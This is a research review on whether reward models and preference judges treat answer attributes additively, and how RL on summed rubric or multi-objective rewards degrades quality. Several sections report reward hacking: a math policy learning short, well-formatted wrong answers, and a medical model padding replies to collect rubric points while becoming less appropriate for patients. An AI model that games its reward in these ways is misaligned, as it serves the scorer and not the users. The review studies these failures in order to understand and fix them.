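where θ is a model's score, z an answer's style feature and γ the effect of that feature. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a second leaderboard, which controls for length, formatting and loading time. Arena has also extended the model to systems made of several components, again by adding one term for each component.

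These adjustments assume log-odds additivity and don't test it. In the LMSYS formula, an extra list changes the log-odds by the same amount whether the answer is short or long, and whichever models are competing. Anyone could test part of this assumption by adding an interaction between length and lists, since Arena publishes its ranking code and an example that loads a public set of votes. The new term should be calculated by multiplying length by number of lists for each answer, then subtracting one product from the other. Multiplying the difference in length by the difference in lists wouldn't work, because that product stays the same when the answers are swapped, and its sign should reverse. Even a good test would cover only style features, because the votes don't show which answers were correct. The styles also came from the models and weren't assigned by an experimenter.

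Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, studied attributes closer to substance. They took written-out reasoning for 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena and 80 questions from a second test, MT-Bench. Three language models scored the reasoning on 12 attributes, and the researchers rated a sample themselves. They then trained a decision-tree model to predict which answer people had preferred. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors.

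Li and colleagues chose this kind of model because it can capture interactions. They report how much each attribute matters, but not whether an additive model would have predicted the votes as well. They rank the attributes with SHAP, which splits each prediction into one contribution per attribute and divides the effect of any interaction among the attributes involved. It would not be surprising if the effect of plausibility depended on whether the argument is correct. They define plausibility as sounding right "regardless of truth", which is good in a correct argument but arguably makes a wrong one worse.

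*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), the closest recent study of people, uses 29,347 rated answers from 1,396 participants to test whether people who say they care about an attribute also reward it more. That would be an interaction between a person and an attribute rather than between attributes. It could make pooled ratings look non-additive, as with the car buyers who disagreed about red sports cars.

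### Model judges

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of model judges, leaves interactions between attributes to future work. The study used 21 language models to compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on each of 87 attributes. A logistic regression that adds up the attribute comparisons correctly predicted about 82% of the judges' overall choices.

The remaining 18% could come from interactions, but it could also arise because the attribute comparisons record which answer has more of something, not how much more. The judges may also be inconsistent or care about something that is not among the 87 attributes. The format also hides the kind of interaction that matters most here. Two equally safe answers and two equally dangerous ones both count as a tie on harmlessness, so the regression can't show whether extra detail helps safe answers and hurts dangerous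 ones.

A second experiment gives weak evidence of interactions. Cao and colleagues tried to make four of the judges agree more closely with reference labels, either by fitting new attribute weights or by fine-tuning the judge itself. With all the training data, fine-tuning did better for three of the four. For the smallest judge, agreement was 72.9% with fine-tuning and 69.5% with new weights. Cao and colleagues suggest that a single set of weights may miss interactions or weights that vary with the question. But fine-tuning can also change how a judge assesses the attributes, so the gap doesn't show that a weighted sum is inadequate.

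Another pair of studies fitted models with and without interactions. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a measure of how well a judge's scores on separate criteria explain its overall verdict. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes the two regressions behind it. One uses only the criterion scores, and the other adds their squares and pairwise products. The measure is the larger of the two regressions' shares of explained variance, and it ranges from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini.

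The gap between the two regressions would have been evidence about additivity, but taking only the larger value discards it. On the data used for fitting, the larger value always belongs to the regression with more terms, since it can fit any pattern the simpler one can. For the judge at the low end of the range, even squares and pairwise interactions leave 90% of the variance in verdicts unexplained, so the choice between a sum and a slightly richer formula is a secondary problem for such a judge.

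Outside AI answers, *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) compares an additive regression with a full interaction model for language models that play jurors. It concludes that the jurors respond to coherent combinations of features in a defendant's statement. Part of its evidence is that the separate coefficients for two features are mostly negative once the regression includes products of features. Each of these coefficients gives a feature's effect when the other features are zero, so it depends on where zero falls on their scales. The coefficients on the products are better evidence, but they concern courtroom statements and may not carry over to helpfulness or style.

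### Judges without a single scale

One can test whether a judge's values are consistent before testing whether they are sums. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) reported an August 2026 test of consistency in six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5. Each model read a short description of a user's preferences and then gave dollar amounts for flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

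Ford and colleagues asked for the most a user would pay for an item. They also presented two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. Suppose a model says the user would pay up to $200 for room A and $260 for room B. If A costs $150 and B costs $180, the user gains $50 from A and $80 from B, so B's price would have to rise by $30 to make the user indifferent. If the model answers $60 when asked for this price change, no single pair of room values fits all its answers.

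Each model answered each of 300 questions 15 times, so that random variation would largely average out. Ford and colleagues then found the item values that best fit the average answers for each of nine combinations of domain and user description. Even the best-fitting values failed a statistical test in all nine cases for five models, and in four cases for the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B.

The typical remaining error was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and between 19% and 45% for hotels. The domains used different sets of questions, so this doesn't prove that models are worse at judging hotels. Each model favoured opposite options under the two ways of asking, by more than chance would explain, in 2% to 12.5% of the 48 comparisons.

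This failure is more basic than a failure of additivity, because an additive representation needs one value for each option before it can split that value into a part for each attribute. Ford and colleagues let each item have any value, so a room's value could include any interaction between, say, its size and its view. They still made one additive assumption by subtracting the price from the item's value. That assumption could account for some of the inconsistency if a model treats the user's budget as a hard limit.

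Ford and colleagues point out that the study did not test reward models. An ordinary reward model gives each answer one number, so the differences between its scores can't contradict one another. Its scores may still be wrong, and it may have learned from inconsistent judgements. The result is more directly relevant to developers who use one language model both to score answers and to compare them, and who treat the scores and comparisons as measurements of the same thing. It is not known how people would do on the same questions.

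### Rewriting answers to change one attribute

Reward models are easier to test than people because one can edit an answer and score it again. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) tried to change only one attribute of each answer, such as sentiment or length, by having GPT-4o rewrite it. GPT-4o also made other changes, such as correcting typos, so they had it rewrite each answer twice, first to change the attribute and then to change it back. They then compared the two rewrites, which cancels the effect of the typo corrections because both rewrites contain them.

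To check the method, they added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. Beginning with a vowel should have no effect on the reward, but a simple comparison and a single rewrite both showed a negative effect that grew with the number of typos. The double rewrite showed almost no effect. On real reward models, the double rewrite gave a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison did.

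RATE estimates an average effect, which can hide an interaction such as the one between detail and danger. The proof that RATE works also assumes that the rewriter's accidental changes don't interact with anything else in the answer, which is itself a form of additivity.

Yet Reber and colleagues also found that an attribute's estimated effect on the reward can differ substantially between answers that originally had the attribute and answers that didn't. If the attribute simply added a fixed amount to the reward, the two effects would be the same. The difference suggests that the attribute interacts with something, perhaps another attribute or the prompt. It might also arise because GPT-4o changes some answers more than others.

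Later methods that rewrite answers do not establish whether attributes interact. *DynaCF* (2026) neutralises the style of the better answer in a pair and measures how much its lead over the worse answer changes. The worse answer's score cancels out, so the result shows only how style affects the better answer. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for evidence of one candidate explanation at a time.

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (October 2026) describes an experiment with 100 correct answers in each of four domains, including school mathematics and programming, and three variants of each answer: one with an error, one with a harmless comment in front, and one with both. A learned reward scored all four versions, which cover every combination of correct or wrong, with or without the comment. Making an answer wrong lowered the reward more than adding the comment changed it, and the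 correct version won between 91.5% and 100% of comparisons, depending on the domain.

The paper averages the effect of correctness over answers with and without the comment, and averages the size of the comment's effect over correct and wrong answers. Two invented sets of scores show what is lost:

| | Correct | Correct, with comment | Wrong | Wrong, with comment | Average effect of correctness | Average size of comment's effect |
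|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Interaction | 5 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

In the second row, the comment improves correct answers and harms wrong ones, but both averages are the same as in the first row. The four scores for each answer would be enough to tell the two cases apart.

### Crossing style with correctness

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) has a similar structure. For each of 1,327 prompts, it has a correct and an incorrect answer (or, for safety prompts, an appropriate and an inappropriate one), each in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing every good answer with every bad one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Liu and colleagues average the results into an "easy" accuracy for comparisons where the good answer has the more elaborate style, a "normal" one where the styles match, and a "hard" one where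 the bad answer has the more elaborate style.

The best of nearly 40 reward models, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, scored 89.0% in the easy case, 74.7% in the normal case and 46.6% in the hard case. This shows that the model favours elaborate answers, but adding separate scores for correctness and style would produce the same pattern. If correctness is worth 1 point and an elaborate style 1.5, the correct answer leads by 2.5 in the easy case and by 1 in the normal case, and trails by 0.5 in the hard case. Another model, SOLAR, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 57.5%, 67.6% and 69.4%, which also fits a sum if plain style earns the extra points.

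A test for interaction would break the normal accuracy down by prompt and style. If correctness and style contribute additively to the score, the correct answer's lead over the incorrect one is the same in all three styles. If a model prefers the correct answer when both are concise but the incorrect one when both use Markdown, independence fails for that prompt. The average over the three styles conceals such reversals, and *AdaJudge* (2026) still describes the same three averages as the benchmark's measures.

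An example from Liu and colleagues has three of the four scores needed to test whether correctness and length interact. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to the same sentence with one word wrong, and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence. Without a score for a longer correct version, we can't tell whether the extra 0.19 is a length bonus for all answers or only for wrong ones.

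Even the full set of scores would need careful interpretation, because answers in the same style category can differ in length. Among the chat prompts, the detailed correct answers average 351 tokens and the detailed incorrect ones average 406. The concise versions are summaries, and summarizing may also make an error easier or harder to notice.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness inside reward models

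In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on human comparisons of helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Training on both often gave worse results than training on one. On Do Not Answer, which tests whether a model prefers refusals when requests are harmful, the harmlessness models were right 89% of the time and the mixed models 31%.

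Tanwar and Atanasova then switched off the 10% of neurons, the individual units inside the models, that were most active on each kind of data. A harmlessness model without its harmlessness neurons lost 12 percentage points on harmlessness tasks and gained slightly on helpfulness tasks. A helpfulness model without its helpfulness neurons lost 7 points on helpfulness tasks and gained about 5 on harmlessness tasks.

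About half of the selected neurons were the same for both objectives, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off these shared neurons had the largest effect in the mixed models, where it lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova also copied the activity of the shared neurons from each single-objective model into a mixed one. On harmlessness tasks, the two sources tended to change the mixed model's accuracy in opposite directions.

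This is good evidence that the two training objectives compete for the same parts of a small network, but it doesn't show whether the reward is additive. For example, helpfulness training might give a positive weight to a neuron that responds to how fully an answer complies with a request, and harmlessness training might give it a negative one. The mixed model's reward could still be a plain sum. Conversely, the reward could be non-additive even if two attributes had separate neurons, because a later layer could multiply their signals. Testing for additivity would require varying helpfulness at fixed levels of harmlessness, which Tanwar and Atanasova didn't do.

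The same limit applies to studies of what a reward model represents. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to predict six attributes, including harmlessness and correctness, from reward models' internal representations. The reward is usually a linear function of that representation. But the representation can contain combinations of attributes, so a linear last step doesn't make the reward additive in the individual attributes.

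### What remains unmeasured

No published study seems to have asked people to compare AI answers that combine each level of one attribute, such as detail, with each level of another, such as danger. No study seems to report an interaction between attributes scored by separate reward heads, or whether such an interaction would disappear on another scale.

The stronger axioms are further from being tested. RM-Bench has only two levels of correctness, so a strict ranking of its six answers to a prompt can test independence but not double cancellation. Testing joint independence requires at least three attributes that vary separately. If a reward model's scores showed an interaction, only human judgements of the same answers could show whether the model had learned something about people's preferences or made a mistake.

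## When does training on a sum go wrong?

Nobody has measured the interactions directly, but several teams have trained language models on summed reward scores and recorded which attributes improved and which got worse. In some of these runs, the total rose while the score for the most important attribute fell.

### Why cheap points come first

Under a weighted sum, each attribute pays a fixed rate, whatever the levels of the others. For a rubric of yes-or-no criteria, let pᵢ be the probability that the policy's answer meets criterion i. The expected reward is

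$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

so raising one of these probabilities by a tenth earns the same amount whether the rest of the answer is excellent or useless. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical rubrics, compares a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care with a reminder to drink enough. Both can earn the same credit, but the decision takes clinical reasoning that the model doesn't reliably have, while the reminder costs it almost nothing.

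The ideal policy can meet two criteria at very different rates even when they have the same weight. Suppose both have weight w, the reference policy meets them independently of each other, and w/β is 5. The ideal policy's odds of meeting each criterion are then exp(5), or about 148, times the reference policy's odds. A reminder that appears in 30% of the reference policy's answers will appear in 98% of the ideal policy's, while a correct decision that the reference policy makes once in 1,000 answers will appear in only 13%.

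Training on a sum goes wrong when the policy has to give up one attribute to get another, or learns one long before the other. If the policy could always meet every criterion, it would, because such answers have the highest total.

### Weights, interactions and learning

A model training on mathematics problems might get one point each for a correct answer, the required format and staying within a length limit. With these equal weights, a short, well-formatted wrong answer, (0,1,1), gets 2 points, while a correct answer that is too long and badly formatted, (1,0,0), gets 1. Any weight above 2 on correctness would rank the correct answer higher, so in this case a sum can work and only the weights are wrong.

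No sum of format and correctness scores can express the rule that format counts only if the answer is right, however the scores are weighted or rescaled. The same is true of the similar rule for length in the GDPO experiments.

Training on a sum can reinforce wrong answers for their format even when correctness has a large weight. With such a weight, the sum puts every right answer above every wrong one and ranks the right ones properly, but it still ranks wrong answers by their format. Suppose the policy gives eight wrong answers to a hard problem, all of acceptable length, and four of them have the right format. GRPO then gives the formatted answers an advantage of 1 and the others −1. These advantages are the same whether correctness has a weight of 1 or 100, because none of the eight answers is correct.

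A policy that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will produce no correct answer in more than 99% of such groups. It learns format and brevity from these groups. If it learns to be brief by leaving out the reasoning, correct answers become even rarer. The order in which the policy learns can therefore make training go wrong even when the weights rank all the answers acceptably.

Lu and Jiang describe a single small step of this process. The average score on attribute m changes by approximately

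$$\Delta \bar r_m \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, R) = \eta \sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

where η is the size of the step and the covariance is taken over the policy's current answers to a prompt, then averaged over prompts. An attribute gets worse if answers with high totals tend to score low on it. Suppose 5% of the answers are correct, all of them too long and badly formatted, and half of all answers are wrong but short and well formatted. With equal weights, the covariance between correctness and the total is 0.0475 − 0.025 − 0.025, or −0.0025. Accuracy falls even though the reward includes a term for it. With a weight of 2 on correctness, the covariance is 0.045 and accuracy rises.

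Training on a sum can fail for several reasons, and the evidence for each is different. If the weights are wrong, the trained policy gets a high total but people don't like the result. If learning is at fault, the model could have reached another policy that scores higher on the same sum. To show that an interaction between attributes is the cause, one would have to show that no fixed weights work and that a reward with the interaction does. A sum can also fail because it leaves out an attribute that people care about.

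### Medical answers that cover more and serve patients worse

The most detailed evidence comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026). The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical questions with rubrics of 20 to 30 criteria each. A judge model decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted sum divided by the total positive weight. The researchers used GRPO for 300 steps, with no penalty for moving away from the reference model, and repeated each main run three times with different random seeds.

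The researchers measured the results in two ways on HealthBench, a public test of medical advice. Coverage is the score on the test's detailed criteria for each question, the same kind used in training. Appropriateness is the score on more general criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Physicians wrote these general criteria, and the researchers kept them out of training.

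Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. With an 8-billion-parameter model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The smaller model's answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message, one of which was to avoid wordy referrals that could distract the user from seeking care.

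The incentive was already visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each edit changed the reward, on a scale of 100:

| Edit | Plain sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
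| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the plain sum, mentioning an item raises the reward a lot, and deleting the most important advice changes the reward no more than a harmless paraphrase does.

The other two columns show rewards that credit criteria in groups. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, and a group counts only if the answer complies with all of its criteria:

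$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here qᵢ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and W is the total weight of the group's criteria. ProRubric, the researchers' own method, also rewrites each group as a single description. Each description includes a failure clause, and an answer that fails in the way the clause describes, such as by delaying urgent care, gets no credit for that group.

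Grouping changes which criterion is worth improving. Suppose three equally weighted criteria have a total weight of 30, and the policy meets each of two easy ones 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. Under a sum, expected reward rises by 10 points per unit of probability for each criterion. If the group instead earns its 30 points only when all three criteria are met, and the policy meets them independently, the rate is 30 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 24.3, for the hard criterion and 30 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 2.7, for each easy one.

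Points earned in one group can still make up for points lost in another. In one training example, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and ProRubric turns 32 criteria into four groups with weights of 59, 118, 36 and 20. An answer that fails to send the user to urgent care gets no credit for the first group, but it can still earn the other 75% of the reward.

### What the controls rule out

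The researchers also tried other changes to the reward to find out what had caused the fall in appropriateness. All the results below are for the smaller model:

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Plain sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum plus a criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
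| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Answers that were 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. Changing only how the criteria combine made more difference. Grouping them without rewording recovered about a third of the loss, and having the judge read the whole list and give one score from 1 to 10 recovered slightly more. This is the strongest evidence so far that adding up the criteria does harm, but it doesn't isolate an interaction between them.

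The test of different weights was limited, and one unsuccessful set doesn't show that every set would fail. The researchers tripled the weights of critical criteria, gave no credit for formatting or duplicate criteria, and turned the credit for needless tests into a small penalty. But only 13.5% of the criteria were critical. If all the weights had started equal, the critical criteria would have ended up with about 38% of the positive weight, and the policy could still have earned most of the reward from other criteria.

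A missing attribute may explain much of the harm. The researchers added a criterion for whether the response answered the question, stayed within its scope and suited the user. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as with grouping, although the reward was still a plain sum. The new criterion had the weight of an average ProRubric group, so it was hard to outweigh. The researchers don't count it as part of ProRubric because it measures nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. Adding it to ProRubric raised appropriateness further, to 43.1, which suggests that the sum had more than one problem.

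The other successful controls aren't evidence for strict all-or-nothing rules either. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group reached 36.3, about the same as the original. A judge who gives one overall score can use criteria that aren't on the list, such as a dislike of padding. Even with grouping, deleting the key advice lowered the score only a little, probably because many groups had already failed on another criterion and had no credit left to lose.

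None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's 54.1, which came from cautious answers that left most of the detailed criteria unmet. Adding a KL penalty to the plain sum raised appropriateness to 49.3 at the strongest setting, but coverage fell to 28.4, so the model had learned little. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers published with the rubrics did better than any of the rewards, reaching 66.3 on appropriateness and matching ProRubric on coverage, but it made the model worse at difficult science questions.

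Language models made all these judgements. The main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). A second judge, from the same family as the one used in training, also found that appropriateness fell under the plain sum, but by 8.2 points rather than 28.1. Two judges that saw pairs of answers without a rubric preferred the untrained model's answers to those of the model trained on the sum, in 66% and 94% of the medical pairs they decided. These two judges disagreed about whether ProRubric had improved on the untrained model. The direction of the plain sum's effect is therefore better established than its size.

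The effect also varied by subject. The researchers trained separate models for science, dialogue and writing and scored them on four general criteria for appropriateness. With the plain sum, scores fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In science, combining the original criteria differently recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so the new wording must have contributed much of the gain.

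The incentive argument does not easily explain the results in writing. Adding correct but unrequested material to an answer raised the reward by 18.9 points in writing, nearly as much as the 22.7 points in medicine, but training made answers more appropriate only in writing. The researchers have not determined why. Evidently, rewarding easy additions at a fixed rate can be harmful in some fields but not others.

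### Format before correctness

The mathematics example with three rewards comes from *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which Yuan, Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 10,000 problems with GRPO, weighting the rewards equally. The length reward was 1 for answers of up to 2,800 tokens and fell to 0 at 3,000.

Between steps 35 and 40, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, so the format and length rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. By then, most answers were short, well formatted and wrong. Average accuracy on three test sets fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% after it. On problems from AIME, the hardest of the three, it fell from 26.0% to 6.8%.

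Yuan and colleagues' remedy, adaptive multi-reward projection, changes the weights during training. With K attributes, the weight on attribute i is

$$w_i = K\,\frac{S_i V_i P_i}{\sum_j S_j V_j P_j}$$

S is large when an attribute's average score is low compared with the others', V is large when its scores vary a lot relative to their average, and P is large when its average has stopped rising or is falling. Suppose accuracy averages 0.1 while format and length both average 0.95. With the default settings, S alone would give accuracy a weight of 2.6 and the others 0.2 each. A correct answer that is too long and badly formatted would then get 2.6 points, while a short, well-formatted wrong answer would get 0.4.

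This raised average accuracy to 60.7%. It is tempting to conclude that fixed weights had trapped the policy, and Yuan and colleagues describe the failure in this way. But the test results for mathematics fit a simpler explanation:

| Training method | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal weights, GRPO | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Fixed equal weights, GDPO | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 74.9 |
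| Adaptive weights, GRPO | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

The model with the lowest accuracy of the three has the highest equally weighted sum. GRPO found a policy with a high total, as it was trained to do, but the total was a poor measure of what people want from a mathematics model. The sum can also hide a large difference in accuracy. The first two rows have nearly the same average, but GDPO, which standardises each reward before adding, is 15 points more accurate.

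The obvious fix is to give correctness a larger fixed weight. Yuan and colleagues set it to twice each of the others, which raised accuracy to 45.9%. However, a weight of 2 only makes (1,0,0) tie with (0,1,1). They report no run with a weight above 2, so it isn't clear how much of the adaptive method's success came from changing the weights over time and how much from giving correctness enough weight.

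Their other experiments give better evidence of a problem with learning. They trained two models to answer questions with citations, rewarding correctness and citation quality, and compared fixed equal weights with adaptive ones. Adaptive weights gave better scores on both attributes, for both models and on both sets of test questions. For example, on the ASQA questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's correctness rose from 60.0 to 66.1 and its citation score from 90.3 to 93.8. A policy that is better on both attributes has a higher total under any positive weights, so training with fixed weights had failed to find the best policy even as measured by the equally weighted total. These are single runs, and one gain is suspiciously large (from 14.8 to 65.3 in correctness), but adaptive weights did better in all four comparisons.

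When attributes rise and fall together, training on a fixed-weight sum leaves less to correct. Yuan and colleagues also trained models on ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the average score was 78.9 with fixed weights and 79.5 with adaptive ones.

None of these experiments is evidence that an interaction caused the failure. The adaptive reward is still a weighted sum at every step, and credit for format never depends on whether the answer is correct.

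### The same sum with different models

Lu and Jiang rewarded accuracy, conciseness and clarity on mathematics problems and compared ten ways of combining these objectives, nine established and one their own. In 19 of 30 runs, accuracy fell well below its peak while another objective improved. Of these 19 runs, 18 used one of two Qwen2.5 models. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B-Base, accuracy fell this way only with the plain sum. These results suggest that learning is part of the problem, because a sum that misrepresents what people want does so whichever model trains on it.

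To check that accuracy wasn't simply unstable, Lu and Jiang also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on accuracy alone. Its final accuracy was 0.535, compared with 0.359 when it trained on all three objectives. Outputs also got shorter on other tasks. One model's programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and the share that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424. Summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, which leaves little room for errors or for content.

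Lu and Jiang's covariance formula predicts only some of these failures. When they trained a model to follow instructions, helpfulness declined slightly, and its covariance with the total was negative on 42% of prompts. But accuracy in mathematics fell from 0.50 to 0.36 even though its covariance with the total was almost never negative. The formula describes one small training step, so it may not predict what happens over hundreds of steps or when a change in some answers affects the rest.

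Their own method raises an objective's weight when its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. At the highest target, accuracy ended up with 74% of the total weight, enough to put any correct answer above any wrong one. Better weights helped but didn't remove the conflict, since final accuracy rose only from 0.358 to 0.435, less than half the way to what training on accuracy alone achieved.

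Verma (2026), a practitioner, describes another case in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. A search agent's reward combined the correctness of its answer with a bonus for using what it had retrieved and penalties for excessive, repeated or malformed searches. At step 500, the agent's answers matched the reference exactly 26.8% of the time on average. By step 1,000, the training score had climbed to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. The agent's answers collapsed around step 1,302. Suspecting that the answers were being cut off, Verma doubled the maximum length, but the collapse came back.

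Well-chosen weights can sometimes keep bonuses from outweighing correctness. Mistral's weights, for example, make it impossible for a wrong answer to outscore a correct one in the right format. Verma blames the structure of the reward and concludes that new weights would only move the problem elsewhere. That goes too far as a general rule, but the argument is stronger for Verma's agent, because its correctness score gives partial credit. An improvement from 0.3 to 0.4 is worth only 0.1, which even small bonuses can outweigh.

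With the extra terms dropped and correctness as the only reward, the agent began to flood its search tool with requests, and training collapsed by about step 600. In the same set of comparisons, training on the plain sum did not collapse, but it did worse than training on a reward that credited good search behaviour only to the extent that the answer was correct. This interaction between search behaviour and correctness seemed to help, though the evidence comes from one agent and a small number of runs.

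### Can weights reach every good trade-off?

Some researchers object to sums on geometric grounds. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one attribute without doing worse on another, and the average scores of all such policies form the Pareto frontier. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) states that weighted sums can't recover policies in the non-convex regions, or dents, of this frontier. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) and *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) make the same claim about language models and give it as a reason to use other methods.

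Suppose policy A averages 1 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, B averages 0 and 1, and C averages 0.4 on both. None of them is better than another on both attributes. If the weights add up to 1, C's weighted sum is always 0.4, while either A's or B's is at least 0.5, so C never has the highest sum.

But a language model can choose its answers at random. If it answers like A half the time and like B the other half, it averages 0.5 on both attributes and beats C on both. The general argument takes one line. Let a new policy use π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise. Its average score on attribute i is

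$$\mathbb{E}_{\lambda\pi_1 + (1-\lambda)\pi_2}[r_i] = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[r_i] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_2}[r_i]$$

Every point on the line between two achievable pairs of averages is therefore achievable too. This makes the set of achievable averages convex, so each point on its frontier is optimal for some set of weights. A KL penalty doesn't change this, because a mixture's KL distance from the reference is at most the average distance of the policies in it.

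In reinforcement learning generally, weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may be random. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, credit this result to Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, for tasks with finitely many states and actions, a mixture of at most K Pareto-optimal deterministic policies is enough to optimise even a non-linear function of the K averages, provided that the function improves whenever any average does. In experiments with language models on up to ten objectives, *Panacea* (2024) reports convex frontiers, as the theory predicts.

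The objection does hold for deterministic policies, which always give the same answer to the same prompt. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) uses them to illustrate which policies a weighted sum can select, and Qiu and colleagues give an example in which a sum misses some Pareto-optimal deterministic policies. A language model's policy is deterministic if the developer always takes the most probable next token. Even then, the model can answer some prompts like A and others like B, so its averages over many prompts can come close to those of a random mixture.

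The frontier can also have a dent when developers search only a narrow family of models. *Evolutionary Soups* combines existing expert models, and the resulting family may not include every mixture of two of its members. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* points out that a model's average scores depend on its parameters in a complicated, non-convex way. That makes the best policy hard to find, perhaps under other reward formulas too, but it doesn't by itself put a dent in the frontier.

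Qiu and colleagues note that weights can give poor control even when they can reach every Pareto-optimal policy. If the frontier is the straight line between A and B, equal weights make every mixture equally good, and any other weights select A or B alone. A KL penalty only partly smooths this jump. If the reference policy answers like A or B equally often and β is 0.05, changing the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.55 and 0.45 raises A's share from 50% to 88%.

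The problem is more serious when the value of an answer isn't a sum of its scores. Peng, Tian and Fain study how to maximise the expected value of a non-linear function of each outcome in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*. Average scores don't determine this expected value. As in Ha and Haddawy's example, one policy can have better averages than another on every attribute and still give answers of lower value. A method that uses only average scores will then choose the worse policy, however thoroughly it explores the frontier.

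## How would one run the check on a set of reward heads?

No published procedure seems to test these axioms on reward heads. The proposal below combines known methods from psychology, market research and work on reward models, and it tests the judges and the heads separately. First, the judges compare whole answers, which shows whether a sum can represent their preferences. The heads then score the same answers, which shows whether the scores are on the right scales and takes almost no extra work.

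### Judges, levels and answers

A developer first has to decide whose preferences the reward should represent. Someone who asks for dangerous instructions may well prefer an answer that provides them, while the developer wants the reward to reflect its safety policy, so the judges should be people who know and apply that policy. The choice of judges can also affect how well any formula fits. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had a language model play 14 personas, from a child to a chief executive, and predicted their ratings of answers from the scores of ten model judges. The predictions explained 69% of the variance in the student's ratings but only 44% in the child's, probably because some personas rate more consistently than others.

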